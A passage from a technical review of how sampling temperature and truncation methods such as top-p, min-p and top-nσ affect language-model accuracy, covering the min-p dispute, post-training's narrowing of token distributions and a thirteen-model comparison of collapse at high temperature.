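Top-p also has the opposite fault at low temperatures, where it can remove plausible tokens. Hewitt and colleagues found that GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 96% after "Donald". Top-p at 0.95 therefore discards every other next token, including names that are quite plausible under the model. This matters for open-ended writing, but hardly at all for a test with one right answer.

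Sampling from the far tail can't be the whole explanation. Nguyen and colleagues also ran Mistral 7B with top-k at 10, which removes all but the ten most probable tokens. Its GSM8K accuracy still fell from 29.8% at T = 0.7 to 0.8% at T = 2, so the tokens that caused this drop must have been among those ten. A token whose logit is 7 below the top token's is 0.09% as likely as the top token at T = 1 and 3% as likely at T = 2. If all nine alternatives are that far behind, the sampler picks one of them at about one step in five at T = 2. The improbable tokens that cause collapse must therefore include the model's second to tenth choices wherever only the first is right.

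Min-p has the same limit. With Mistral 7B on GSM8K at T = 3, it scored zero at settings of 0.1 or lower. Raising the setting to 0.7, which keeps only tokens at least 70% as probable as the most probable token, brought accuracy to 40.4%. A rule this strict is close to greedy decoding, which scored 39.4%.

### The order of truncation and scaling

Truncation can come before or after temperature scaling. The order doesn't affect top-k, since scaling never changes the ranking of tokens, and it doesn't affect top-nσ either. It does affect top-p and min-p, because they depend on token probabilities, which temperature changes.

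In the seven-token example, applying top-p at 0.9 before temperature scaling keeps only "A" and "B", because the cutoff is based on the probabilities at T = 1. Scaling to T = 2 then gives "A" 73% and "B" 27%, so the choice between the letters becomes more random, but "Well" cannot be selected. If scaling comes first, "Well" has a 4.9% chance. In the larger toy example, truncating first leaves only the good token, which is then selected at any temperature.

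Programs differ in whether they truncate or scale by temperature first. According to La Rosa, llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, truncates first by default, while Nguyen and colleagues describe scaling first as the more common practice. A setting such as "T = 2, top-p 0.9" can therefore produce noise in one program and readable text in another. The difference is small at ordinary temperatures. In La Rosa's main tests, reversing the order changed accuracy by at most 4 points at T = 0.7 and 1.0.

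Two samplers published in 2026, p-less sampling and Min-k, try to make truncation independent of temperature. According to La Rosa, both choose the cutoff at each step from the shape of the distribution, so temperature does not change which tokens they keep. P-less sampling also has no parameter for the user to set.

In *Min-k Sampling*, Ding, Li and colleagues accept that top-nσ already has this independence but object that it relies on a statistic of all the logits, which noise in the tail can distort. In the seven-token example, lowering the three fragments' logits from 0 to −4 would make them even less likely and leave the leading tokens' logits unchanged. But the standard deviation would rise from 2.2 to 4.0, the cutoff would fall to about 2, and top-nσ would now keep "C". Min-k avoids this by using the local shape of the distribution.

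The practical gain appears only at extreme temperatures. La Rosa notes that in Min-k's own evaluation, top-k, top-p and min-p score within a point of one another on GSM8K at T = 1.0, and the samplers' scores diverge only above T = 2.

### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues presented min-p as better than other samplers in both quality and diversity, "especially at higher temperatures". ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, selected their paper for an oral presentation in 2025. Their main table gives results for Mistral 7B.

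| Accuracy, Mistral 7B | GPQA, T = 1.0 | GPQA, T = 2.0 | GSM8K, T = 1.0 | GSM8K, T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 22.8% | 5.8% | 17.5% | 0.0% |
| Top-p | 25.0% | 6.5% | 27.7% | 0.7% |
| Min-p | 25.9% | 26.3% | 30.9% | 18.4% |

On GPQA at T = 2.0, min-p scored 26.3%, which is about what random guessing would score, so its gain probably comes from more valid answers and not from better reasoning. On GSM8K at T = 1.5, its rise from zero to 18.4% is a real improvement, but the same model and sampler scored 35.2% at T = 0.7.

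Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the evidence and concluded that it does not show min-p to be better. They began with a study in which people rated stories for quality and diversity. The original analysis had left out the scores for plain sampling, a third of the total, and had pooled all the conditions into a single test, including one with an unusually strict top-p setting of 0.1. Schaeffer and colleagues ran 12 separate comparisons at the looser settings. Min-p was significantly better in five, but after they corrected for the number of tests, it was significantly better only in quality against plain sampling at T = 3.

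They then ran a much larger GSM8K experiment with nine models, each with and without post-training, four samplers, and 31 temperatures from 0 to 3. Testing more settings gives a sampler more chances of a lucky high score, so they compared each sampler's best result from the same number of randomly chosen settings. In a blog post of the same title, Schaeffer (2025) reports that the sampler made little difference for 15 of the 18 models and that top-p did better for the other three. After Nguyen and colleagues objected to the prompt format, a second run gave nearly the same results, except that min-p did better with two Gemma 2 models.

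The experiment measures something different from Nguyen's table. It shows that a user who is free to choose the temperature gains little from min-p, but it does not test what happens to a user who has to work at T = 2. The best of many settings will usually have a low temperature, where the tail has little probability and every sampler does about equally well. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves write that the data "weakly suggest" a benefit at higher temperatures, where absolute performance is clearly worse.

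The closest thing to a reply is the revised version of *Turning Up the Heat*. In it, Nguyen and colleagues defend comparisons at fixed temperatures, arguing that users commonly choose a temperature and keep it. They restored the missing scores and withdrew a claim, based on a search with many false positives, that 54,000 software repositories used min-p. They also added a second study with human raters, who read complete stories by Llama 3 70B and were told to penalise incoherence.

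| Quality, out of 10 | Plain sampling | Top-p 0.9 | Min-p 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 7.43 | 6.67 | 7.57 |
| T = 2 | 1.03 | 7.37 | 7.50 |
| T = 3 | 1.03 | 1.23 | 5.80 |

Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p clearly beats the other methods only at settings where its own scores are lower than at some milder setting, so a user who wants good stories has no reason to use those settings. The table supports this, but it also supports the view that collapse comes from sampling improbable tokens. As temperature rises, plain sampling fails first, top-p lasts longer, and min-p lasts longest. With a looser top-p of 0.95, quality at T = 2 was only 1.37, as expected if a slightly higher p lets in thousands of improbable tokens.

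Nguyen and colleagues attribute the milder results of their first study to Hugging Face's Transformers library, which they say applies temperature after truncation. This explanation is doubtful, because the implementation notes in the same paper describe the library as applying temperature first, and the order cannot affect plain sampling, which has no truncation. Yet the quality score for plain sampling at T = 3 was about 6.8 in the first study and 1.03 in the second. The raters' new instructions may account for part of the drop, but a truncation setting left on by default in the first study would also explain why its text was more readable.

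Some of the revised figures need checking as well. For min-p at 0.1, the paper gives the 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama models identical GSM8K accuracies of 75.44%, 52.08% and 2.50% at T = 1.5, 2.0 and 3.0. The smaller model scored 73.01% at T = 1.0, so 75.44% at T = 1.5 would mean it improved as the temperature rose. A copying error is more likely. Min-p's advantage at high temperature does not depend on these figures, because min-p at 0.05 also beats top-p by a wide margin for both models at T = 1.5 and 2.0.

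## The view that training decides how much temperature a model can take

In the toy calculation, the harm a temperature does depends on how far the right token leads the others, and training sets that lead. Models first learn to predict ordinary text, where a question may be followed by an answer, another question or an advertisement. A model with only this training is called a base model. Post-training then teaches it to respond in a particular way. If this gives the right token a larger lead, the same temperature does less harm, and the model has learned to tolerate high temperature.

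### How post-training narrows the choice of tokens

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the narrowing with a quantity they call the branching factor:

branching factor = exp(H/N)

H is the total entropy, or uncertainty, of an output of N tokens. The result is the effective number of choices at an average step. It is 1 if every token is certain and 4 if every step is an even choice among four tokens. In the earlier example with "A", "B" and "Well", it is 1.1 at T = 0.5, 1.6 at T = 1 and 2.3 at T = 2.

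Yang and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on tasks ranging from exam questions to story writing, at T = 1 and top-p 0.9. Post-training cut the branching factor to between a half and a fifth of the base model's. At the start of a reply, where a one-letter answer would go, it sometimes fell from about 12 to 1.2. Post-training affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did.

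No single stage of post-training accounts for the effect. Yang and colleagues compared versions of OLMo 2 from several stages on story writing. In the 7-billion-parameter model, training on example replies cut the branching factor by 42.3%, and training on preferences between replies cut it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the figures were 14.9% and 25.6%.

The predictable continuations may already exist in the base model. In another experiment, the base version of Llama 3 70B wrote most of each reply, but wherever it gave no next token a high probability, the much smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct supplied one word. Most of these words came early in the reply, and the base model's branching factor then dropped. Yang and colleagues suggest that post-training mainly steers a model towards stock openings such as "Sure", after which the rest of the reply becomes predictable.

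They also replaced the beginning of a text with random tokens. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model went on writing, in both base and post-trained models. The jump supports the idea that stray tokens make a model less certain about what comes next. The later fall is the recovery that the toy calculation leaves out. At T = 2, however, the model might sample new stray tokens before it had recovered from the old ones.

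The branching factor is an imperfect measure of how much temperature a model can tolerate, because it is calculated after top-p has removed most of the tail. In the toy vocabulary with 128,000 tail tokens, the branching factor is 1 whether the good token's lead is 20 or 15, but under plain sampling at T = 1.3 a tail draw is far more likely with the smaller lead. A low branching factor therefore suggests that a model will tolerate high temperature, but only tests at different temperatures can confirm it.

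### Grover's comparison of three models

In *Reliability Under Randomness*, Grover gave three models 240 arithmetic problems and instructed them to return only the final number. Half the problems involved tracking variables, and half were expressions such as (45 − 12) × 3 + 7. Each model answered every problem once with greedy decoding and four times at each of T = 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, without truncation, for 9,360 outputs in total.

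| Model | Training | Compliance, greedy | Compliance, T = 1.0 | Accuracy, greedy | Accuracy, T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-7B | Base | 0% | about 1% | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Instruction-tuned | 100% | 100% | 11.7% | 12.1% |
| Mixtral-8×7B | Instruction-tuned | 58.8% | 56.7% | 30.4% | 30.3% |

OLMoE and Mixtral are sparse (mixture-of-experts) models, while Qwen2.5-3B is dense, so it uses all its parameters for every token. Only OLMoE lost accuracy as temperature rose. Grover concludes that instruction tuning matters more than sparse architecture, and suggests that the tuning works by concentrating probability on the requested output. A base model spreads its probability over explanations, reasoning and asides.

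Mixtral's results show that a sparse model can be stable up to T = 1, but the evidence about instruction tuning is weaker. OLMoE missed the required format at every temperature, including under greedy decoding, so temperature did not cause the failure. Its loss of accuracy is also small, about five of the 240 problems. The scoring may have added to its errors, because it took the first integer in each output as the answer, so a reply that began by restating the expression above would be graded on "45".

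OLMoE differs from the other models in family and size as well as training. It uses about 1.3 billion parameters per token, compared with 3.1 billion for Qwen and 13 billion for Mixtral. Grover acknowledges that the experiment needed a dense base model. An instruction-tuned version of OLMoE would be an even better addition because it would hold family and size constant. The experiment also tested no temperature above 1.0, and Gemma still scored 92% at that temperature in Beacon.

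An accuracy test by Yang and colleagues avoids several of these problems. It compares two versions of the same models on science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The prompts include five worked examples, which show even a base model what an answer should look like. The results below are for plain sampling.

| Model | T = 0.6 | T = 1.0 | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
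| Llama 3 70B, base | 74.0% | 63.5% | 14% |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 77.6% | 75.9% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 53.5% | 37.0% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 61.5% | 50.5% | 18% |

The instruction-tuned version lost less of its accuracy at both sizes, which supports Grover's conclusion better than Grover's own data does. Size also mattered, since the instruction-tuned 8B model lost a larger share of its accuracy than the 70B base model. That 8B model is an exception to Yang and colleagues' summary that post-trained models typically vary by less than 10%. The test does not separate unreadable answers from wrong ones.

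### Instruction following at higher temperatures

Li, Sleem and colleagues (2025) tested higher temperatures in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature on Large Language Models*. They tested twelve instruction-tuned models on six abilities at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 1.9. They measured instruction following with InfoBench, which splits each instruction into separate requirements and scores a reply by the share it meets.

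Instruction-following scores were flat up to T = 1.0 and then fell abruptly. Li and colleagues call the temperature at which such a change occurs the mutation temperature.

| Model size | Models | Average score | Scores fell between | Largest relative variation in any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (1–4 billion parameters) | 5 | 0.49 | T = 1.0 and 1.3 | 155% |
| Medium (6–13 billion) | 4 | 0.68 | T = 1.3 and 1.6 | 117% |
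| Large (40–80 billion) | 3 | 0.73 | T = 1.6 and 1.9 | 22% |

The large models declined moderately but did not collapse. All twelve models had instruction tuning, so that alone cannot explain the differences between the groups. The small models were also the newest, so more recent training did not make up for their size.

The main runs used top-p at 0.9, so the models might have failed at lower temperatures under plain sampling. In the toy vocabulary, this setting admits tail tokens once the good token's probability falls below 90%. For leads of 17, 20 and 25, this happens at temperatures of 1.22, 1.43 and 1.79, one in each of the three intervals in the table. These leads were chosen to fit, but modest differences in lead between models could produce the pattern. If larger models give the right token a larger lead, the effect of size is compatible with the tail account.

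Li and colleagues also varied top-p from 0.8 to 1.0, the value at which it removes no tokens, and found that the instruction-following curves kept a similar shape. But a top-k of 5 still limited sampling to the five most likely tokens, so this does not show how the models behave without truncation.

GPT-3.5 graded the InfoBench replies, and Li and colleagues concede that its accuracy is hard to verify without checking each case by hand. Its grades also cover requirements other than format. However, the summarisation scores, which measure overlap with expert-written summaries and so need no judge, show much the same order by model size. Small models' scores dropped sharply at high temperature, medium models' scores held up to higher temperatures, and no large model's score varied by more than about 4%.

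The paper is inconsistent about large models. Its results section places their decline in instruction following between T = 1.6 and 1.9, but its conclusion puts their mutation temperature above 2.0. Its description of an extra experiment, which went up to T = 4.0, gives no specific mutation temperature for them. That experiment used only one model of each size, and the large one was Mixtral, which may tolerate higher temperatures than the average large model. That would also fit Mixtral's unchanged score in Beacon at T = 2.

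The twelve models date from 2023 and 2024. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) has data on the flat part of the curve for newer models. It compares T = 0 with T = 1 on 1,094 questions for Gemma-4-31B, GPT-OSS-120B and the 35-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6. The share of questions with complete answers changed by at most 0.46 percentage points, even though failed generations counted against the models. Three of the four are mixture-of-experts models, which fits Grover's finding about architecture. The comparison does not go above T = 1.

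### Versions of one model above T = 1

The most direct test would be to run a base model and its instruction-tuned version above T = 1 and count the valid answers from each. Schaeffer and colleagues ran both versions of each model on GSM8K at temperatures up to T = 3, including under plain sampling. They compared the samplers rather than the two versions, but they have published the runs, so other researchers could use them for this test.

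Du, Yang and Welleck (2025), in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, come closest to such a comparison. They drew many answers to each of 200 competition mathematics problems and took a majority vote over 128 of those answers. For each model, they found the range of temperatures at which accuracy stayed within two percentage points of its peak. The table gives the highest temperature in that range.

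| Model | Base | General instruction tuning | Training on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Llemma 7B | 0.7 | not tested | 1.5 |

General instruction tuning did not raise the temperature limit for Mistral or Llama 3.1, but training on mathematics did. On a programming test, the instruction-tuned version had a higher limit than its base model in four of six pairs and the same limit in the other two. Training close to the task may therefore matter more than instruction tuning in general.

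The results also fit the idea that concentrating probability on few tokens protects a model from high temperature. Du and colleagues measured each model's average entropy at T = 0.5 and found that models with lower entropy did best at higher temperatures. The correlation between entropy and the midpoint of the best temperature range was −0.90 for mathematics and −0.78 for programming.

However, these limits do not show the temperature at which individual outputs collapse. A majority vote can succeed despite many broken outputs if enough of the readable ones agree, and the mathematics runs used top-k truncation at 20. The programming test had no truncation, but it counted a problem as solved if any of 128 programs worked. For single answers under plain sampling, La Rosa found that Hermes-3 lost half as much accuracy as Llama-3.1-8B, which shares its base model but had different post-training.

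### The cost of a narrow distribution

A model that concentrates its probability on a few continuations also tends to give similar replies. Yun, An and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in *The Price of Format* by sending models the same requests with and without chat templates, the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. These markers appear throughout the training of instruction-tuned models.

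In one test, they requested a random news item 1,024 times. Without the template, the topics included sport, health and politics, but with it the items were overwhelmingly about science. At T = 1 and top-p 0.9, output was more varied without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons across five models and nine tasks. Raising the temperature increased variety both with and without the template, but much less with it. Asking the model to be creative usually did not eliminate the difference.

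The model's weights were the same in both conditions, so the narrow distribution depends partly on a cue the model learned in training. The same cue helps it follow instructions. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B with a chat template and tested it on GSM8K and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. They also trained a version on plain instructions and used it without a template.

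| Version of Llama 3.2 3B | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 18.0% | 26.2% |
| Trained and used with the template | 30.9% | 39.4% |
| Trained with the template, used without it | 16.5% | 23.9% |
| Trained and used without the template | 31.4% | 43.6% |

Without its template, the tuned model did slightly worse than the base model. The version that never had a template did well on both tests, and its output was more varied than the templated model's on eight of the nine tasks, so some of the sameness is avoidable. The scores in the table come from decoding at temperature zero, and the tests at higher temperatures measured variety, so the study does not show whether a template also preserves a required format when the temperature rises.

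Training can even widen a distribution without breaking the format. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned twelve models on requests for a single random number from a stated distribution, with no other text (*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*). At T = 1 without truncation, the models' error on new distributions typically fell to between a half and a quarter of its original size. Models whose outputs were almost all valid before fine-tuning also improved, so the gain did not come from better formatting.

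The effect carried over to other requests, such as naming a random city. The number of candidate first tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability rose by a factor of ten to a hundred. Some models got worse at other tasks, especially arithmetic.

Raising the temperature is a riskier way to produce this kind of variety. Suppose a model has to pick a random number from 1 to 10, and its logit for "7" is 5 above those of the other nine numbers and 20 above those of 128,000 tail tokens. At T = 1, it picks "7" 94% of the time. At T = 2, "7" falls to 13%, and all ten numbers together have only 23% of the probability, while the tail has the other 77%. Fine-tuning can raise the logits of the other nine numbers without raising those of the tail. A model needs a large logit gap between valid and invalid tokens to keep its format at high temperature, but it does not have to favour one valid answer.

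## Improbable tokens or training: a comparison of thirteen models

La Rosa varied both the model and the sampler in a single set-up, whereas truncation experiments vary only the sampler and comparisons of base and tuned models mostly vary only the model. La Rosa's study therefore bears most directly on whether sampling or training causes the collapse.

### The models and the runs

La Rosa kept the questions, prompts, token limits and parser the same and varied the model, the temperature and the sampler. Each test had 50 questions. Each model answered each question three times at each setting, or once under greedy decoding, so most of the accuracies below are based on 150 outputs. The study included 232,700 graded outputs in total.

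All thirteen models are instruction-tuned and have between 1.7 and 12 billion parameters, small enough for a consumer graphics card. The main run covered seven of them at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3, with eight decoding methods: greedy decoding, plain temperature sampling, top-p, top-k, min-p, top-nσ, and variants of top-p and min-p that truncate before temperature scaling.

Six more models took a shorter test with only greedy decoding and plain sampling. Before running the last four, La Rosa set a rule for which of them would go on to the full comparison. A model qualified if, between T = 0.7 and T = 1.3 on either test, its accuracy fell by at least 15 percentage points, its share of capped outputs rose by at least 20 points, or its share of outputs with the exact closing sentence fell by at least 20 points. Hermes-3, Qwen3.5-9B and OLMo-3 qualified, and Gemma-4-E4B did not.

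### Six models lose much of their accuracy by T = 1.3

The table gives accuracy under plain sampling on MMLU-Pro, which has the longer answers, and the loss on GSM8K for comparison. The number in most names is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.3 | Points lost, 0.7 to 1.3 (95% interval) | Points lost on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 38.0% | 10.0% | 38 (28 to 48) | 30 |
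| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.0% | 33.3% | 3.3% | 37 (27 to 47) | 38 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.3% | 59.3% | 32.7% | 29 (18 to 40) | 9 |
| Hermes-3-8B | 46.7% | 36.0% | 27.3% | 19 (10 to 29) | 12 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 39.3% | 40.7% | 22.0% | 17 (10 to 25) | 7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.0% | 42.7% | 27.3% | 17 (9 to 25) | 4 |
| Mistral-7B | 29.3% | 34.7% | 20.0% | 9 (1 to 18) | −1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.3% | 66.0% | 58.0% | 7 (−1 to 16) | 4 |
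| Gemma-4-E4B | 63.3% | 55.3% | 58.7% | 5 (0 to 10) | 3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 63.3% | 64.7% | 60.0% | 3 (−4 to 11) | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.7% | 60.0% | 58.0% | 3 (−5 to 9) | −2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.0% | 47.3% | 47.3% | 1 (−7 to 9) | 5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.0% | 60.7% | 64.7% | −1 (−6 to 5) | 3 |

La Rosa calls the top six models fragile and the other seven robust. With 50 questions, the intervals are wide, and those of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B overlap even though the two models are in different groups. Mistral also had little accuracy to lose, since random guessing among ten options scores 10%. It lost about a third of its score, and Llama-3-8B lost a little more.

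Instruction tuning in general cannot explain the differences, because every model had it. Size doesn't explain them either. Qwen3-1.7B hardly changed, while Llama-3.2-3B, almost twice as large, fell to 3.3%. Newer models aren't consistently more robust either. Llama-3.1-8B lost more than twice as much as its predecessor Llama-3-8B, and Qwen3.5-9B, released in 2026, is fragile, while the older Qwen3-8B is robust.

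Llama-3-8B's classification as fragile is the least certain of the group. The server reported a token count of zero for 37 of its 44 capped outputs on MMLU-Pro at T = 1.3, and La Rosa counts these as degenerate outputs of full length. Without them, the model would have 41 correct answers out of 113, or 36%, only 8 points below its accuracy at T = 0.7. But dropping them would probably be a mistake, because the same problem affected 44% of Llama-3.2-3B's capped outputs, and that model collapsed just as badly in other software.

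### What replaces the lost answers

In all six fragile models, the share of outputs that were capped or had no readable answer rose by 26 to 78 points, while the share that ended normally with a wrong answer fell or stayed flat. If the models had only become worse at the questions, the share of wrong answers would have risen. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, at least 21% of outputs ended with a wrong answer at T = 0.7, but at most 14% did at T = 1.3, because the other 86% had hit the token limit.

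To tell noise from long solutions among the capped outputs, La Rosa had Claude Fable 5.1, a model from Anthropic, label 152 outputs from Llama-3.1-8B and three robust models. The labelling model saw the task and the raw text but not which model or temperature had produced it. These are its labels for the 51 capped outputs in the sample:

| Source of the capped outputs | Number | Degenerate | Coherent but cut off | Other |
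|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, T = 0.7 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, T = 1.3 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Three robust models, T = 0.7 | 14 | 0 | 13 | 1 |
| Three robust models, T = 1.3 | 21 | 8 | 9 | 4 |

None of the capped outputs at T = 0.7 was noise. At T = 1.3, all of Llama's capped outputs were noise. Some of the robust models' capped outputs were too, so these models fail in the same way but less often.

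The sample is small. If the true share of degenerate outputs were 69%, all eight outputs would still be degenerate 5% of the time. The labelling model marked 34 of its 152 labels as borderline. Llama-3.1-8B was the only fragile model whose outputs it labelled, so it is only an inference that the capped outputs of the other five fragile models are noise.

The audit also covered 26 outputs that the parser could not read. Fifteen contained a clear answer in an unexpected form, and four were refusals. The term "compliance failure" fits both well. Six others were degenerate, and one was cut off. La Rosa deliberately sampled more of the doubtful cases, so these counts don't measure how common each kind is.

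### The answers that survive

Some outputs at T = 1.3 still reach the required closing sentence. If high temperature ruins some answers but leaves the rest unaffected, these outputs should be as good as those from greedy decoding. La Rosa compared the two on the same questions, counting each question once for every T = 1.3 output that reached the closing sentence.

| Model, MMLU-Pro at T = 1.3 | Surviving outputs | Correct | Correct under greedy decoding |
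|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19 | 15 | 15 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 45 | 33 | 33 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59 | 49 | 50 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98 | 41 | 45 |
| Hermes-3-8B | 86 | 41 | 55 |
| Mistral-7B (robust) | 111 | 28 | 51 |

Of the six fragile models, three match greedy decoding and three fall below it, Llama-3.2-3B by only one answer. Hermes-3 has the only large gap in this group. Mistral, which is outside the group, has a larger one.

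Using the same questions for greedy decoding controls for easier questions being more likely to yield an attempt that reaches the closing sentence, but not for differences between attempts at the same question. Of three attempts, the one that reaches the closing sentence is probably the one with the fewest stray tokens, and so the most like greedy decoding. The match for Llama-3.1-8B therefore can't show that the reasoning in a typical attempt at T = 1.3 is sound before the output breaks down.

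For Hermes-3 and Mistral, high temperature seems to have damaged the reasoning in outputs that kept their format. A stray token can damage the reasoning if it changes a number or a step without making the text incoherent. La Rosa cites earlier work that found models become less accurate at mathematics at high temperature and attributed this to wrong tokens at a few critical positions.

### Where robust models collapse

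For three models, La Rosa continued the test up to T = 2.0. The last column gives the collapse temperature, at which accuracy first fell below half its value at T = 0.7.

| Accuracy under plain sampling | T = 0.7 | T = 1.3 | T = 1.5 | T = 1.7 | T = 2.0 | Collapse temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 45% | 9% | 1% | 0% | 1.5 |
| GSM8K: Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 89% | 69% | 23% | 2% | 1.7 |
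| GSM8K: Gemma-3-12B | 92% | 89% | 77% | 49% | 8% | 2.0 |
| MMLU-Pro: Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 3% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 1.3 |
| MMLU-Pro: Qwen2.5-7B | 65% | 57% | 25% | 4% | 0% | 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro: Gemma-3-12B | 63% | 60% | 24% | 6% | 0% | 1.5 |

Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 count as robust at T = 1.3, but by T = 2.0 neither gets any MMLU-Pro question right. "Robust" here means only that a model's collapse temperature is above 1.3. The scores of zero are well below the 10% expected from guessing, so most outputs must have lacked an answer the parser could read.

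La Rosa's claim that the three models collapse in order, with Llama first and Gemma last, is true on GSM8K. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 both collapse at a temperature of 1.5, and the tested temperatures, which are 0.2 or more apart, are too far apart to show which collapses first.

### Software, precision and choice of questions

The main results come from llama.cpp running quantized models, whose weights are stored in fewer bits to save memory. Either the program or the lost precision might have caused the collapse, so La Rosa reran three models in Hugging Face's Transformers library, using the official weights or a copy of them. At full 16-bit precision, Llama-3.2-3B lost 40 points on GSM8K and 36 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 38 and 37 in llama.cpp. Llama-3.1-8B, which had to run in 8-bit form to fit in memory, lost 43 points on both. Qwen3-4B again kept its accuracy.

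These reruns confirm the collapse but not its exact size, because the uncertainty on each difference between programs spans about 20 points. Compressing the weights further made little difference. Llama-3.1-8B lost 38 to 47 points on MMLU-Pro at four levels of compression from 8 bits down to 3, while none of the robust models in the main run lost more than 12 on either test.

The choice of questions was another possible problem. La Rosa used the first 50 questions in MMLU-Pro, which are all about business because the benchmark is sorted by subject. A second set of 50, drawn from all 14 subjects, gave similar results for the three models tried. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 44.7% to 1.3%, while Qwen2.5-7B lost 6 points and Gemma-3-12B lost 7.

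### Finding fragile models without an answer key

A user can check two of the three criteria in La Rosa's rule without knowing the correct answers. The user runs the same prompts at T = 0.7 and T = 1.3 and counts how many outputs hit the token limit and how many contain the required sentence. Under the rule, a model is fragile if the first count rises by 20 points or the second falls by 20 points at the higher temperature.

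On MMLU-Pro, changes in these two counts identify exactly the six fragile models. Neither count changed by more than 11 points in any robust model. A user needs both counts, because the share of Qwen3.5-9B's outputs that hit the limit rose by only 13 points, while the share with the closing sentence fell by 31. Because the test measures changes, it does not penalise a model that is merely long-winded. Gemma-4-E4B, for example, hit the limit on 26% of its outputs at T = 0.7 and on only slightly more, 32%, at T = 1.3.

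La Rosa set the thresholds after seeing most of the models, and only four were tested afterwards. Which models are flagged also depends on the prompts. On GSM8K, where answers are shorter, the same counts would flag only Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B.

### How much truncation restores

If improbable tokens cause the collapse, discarding them should restore the lost accuracy in the same model at the same temperature. La Rosa tested this on four fragile models. The MMLU-Pro results below are from the sampler comparison. Its baselines differ slightly from those in the earlier table because they come from a separate run or, for Llama-3.1-8B, are averaged over the compression levels.

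| Model | Plain, T = 0.7 | Plain, T = 1.3 | Top-p 0.95, T = 1.3 | Top-k 40, T = 1.3 | Min-p 0.05, T = 1.3 | Top-nσ 1.0, T = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.8% | 7.0% | 16.0% | 26.8% | 39.5% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60.0% | 38.0% | 53.3% | 53.3% | 55.3% | 59.3% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 42.7% | 26.0% | 38.7% | 34.7% | 46.0% | 38.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 42.0% | 26.7% | 36.7% | 37.3% | 42.7% | 40.0% |

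Every sampler helped every model. On both tests, the best sampler for each model brought accuracy to within six points of that model's accuracy at temperature 0.7. La Rosa picked the best sampler after seeing the results, so one chosen in advance would recover somewhat less accuracy.

With top-k at 40, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy recovered only to 26.8%, so a large part of the harm must come from within the forty most probable tokens, much as it did for Mistral in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues. Top-nσ, which usually keeps far fewer tokens when the model is confident, recovered all the lost accuracy.

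Changing the order of top-p and temperature scaling gives further evidence. Applying top-p first removes more of the improbable tokens, and it raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 16.0% to 37.5% at the same temperature and top-p setting.

In the sweep to T = 2.0, top-p delayed the collapse in three of the six combinations of model and test. Min-p delayed it further, and top-nσ prevented it in all six.

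Truncation helped little where plain sampling had lost no accuracy. Across 96 comparisons on six robust models at T = 0.7 and 1.0, the largest gain was 3.3 points. This agrees with Schaeffer and colleagues, who found little difference between samplers when each ran at its best temperature. La Rosa also reports a correlation of 0.89 between the accuracy lost with plain sampling and the accuracy gained with the best sampler. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because an unluckily low score for plain sampling increases both the loss and the gain.

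### One base model with two kinds of post-training

Truncation shows how the collapse happens, but not why Llama-3.1-8B collapses at a temperature where Qwen3-8B does not. The best clue in La Rosa's data is Hermes-3, which Nous Research made from the same base model as Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, so the two differ only in their post-training.

Hermes-3 lost 19 points on MMLU-Pro, half of the 38 that Llama lost. It lost 17 in a repeat of the test. Nearly all of the difference between the models comes from the share of valid answers, which fell from 95% to 59% for Hermes-3 and from 81% to 19% for Llama. Accuracy among valid answers fell only slightly in both models.

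*Hermes 3 Technical Report* (Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang, 2024) gives Hermes-3 a score of 62% on IFEval, a test of checkable instructions, compared with 80% for Meta's version. If the collapse were a lapse in instruction following, Meta's version should have resisted it better. A single pair of models can't prove it, but this comparison suggests that skill at following instructions and tolerance of high temperature are separate properties.

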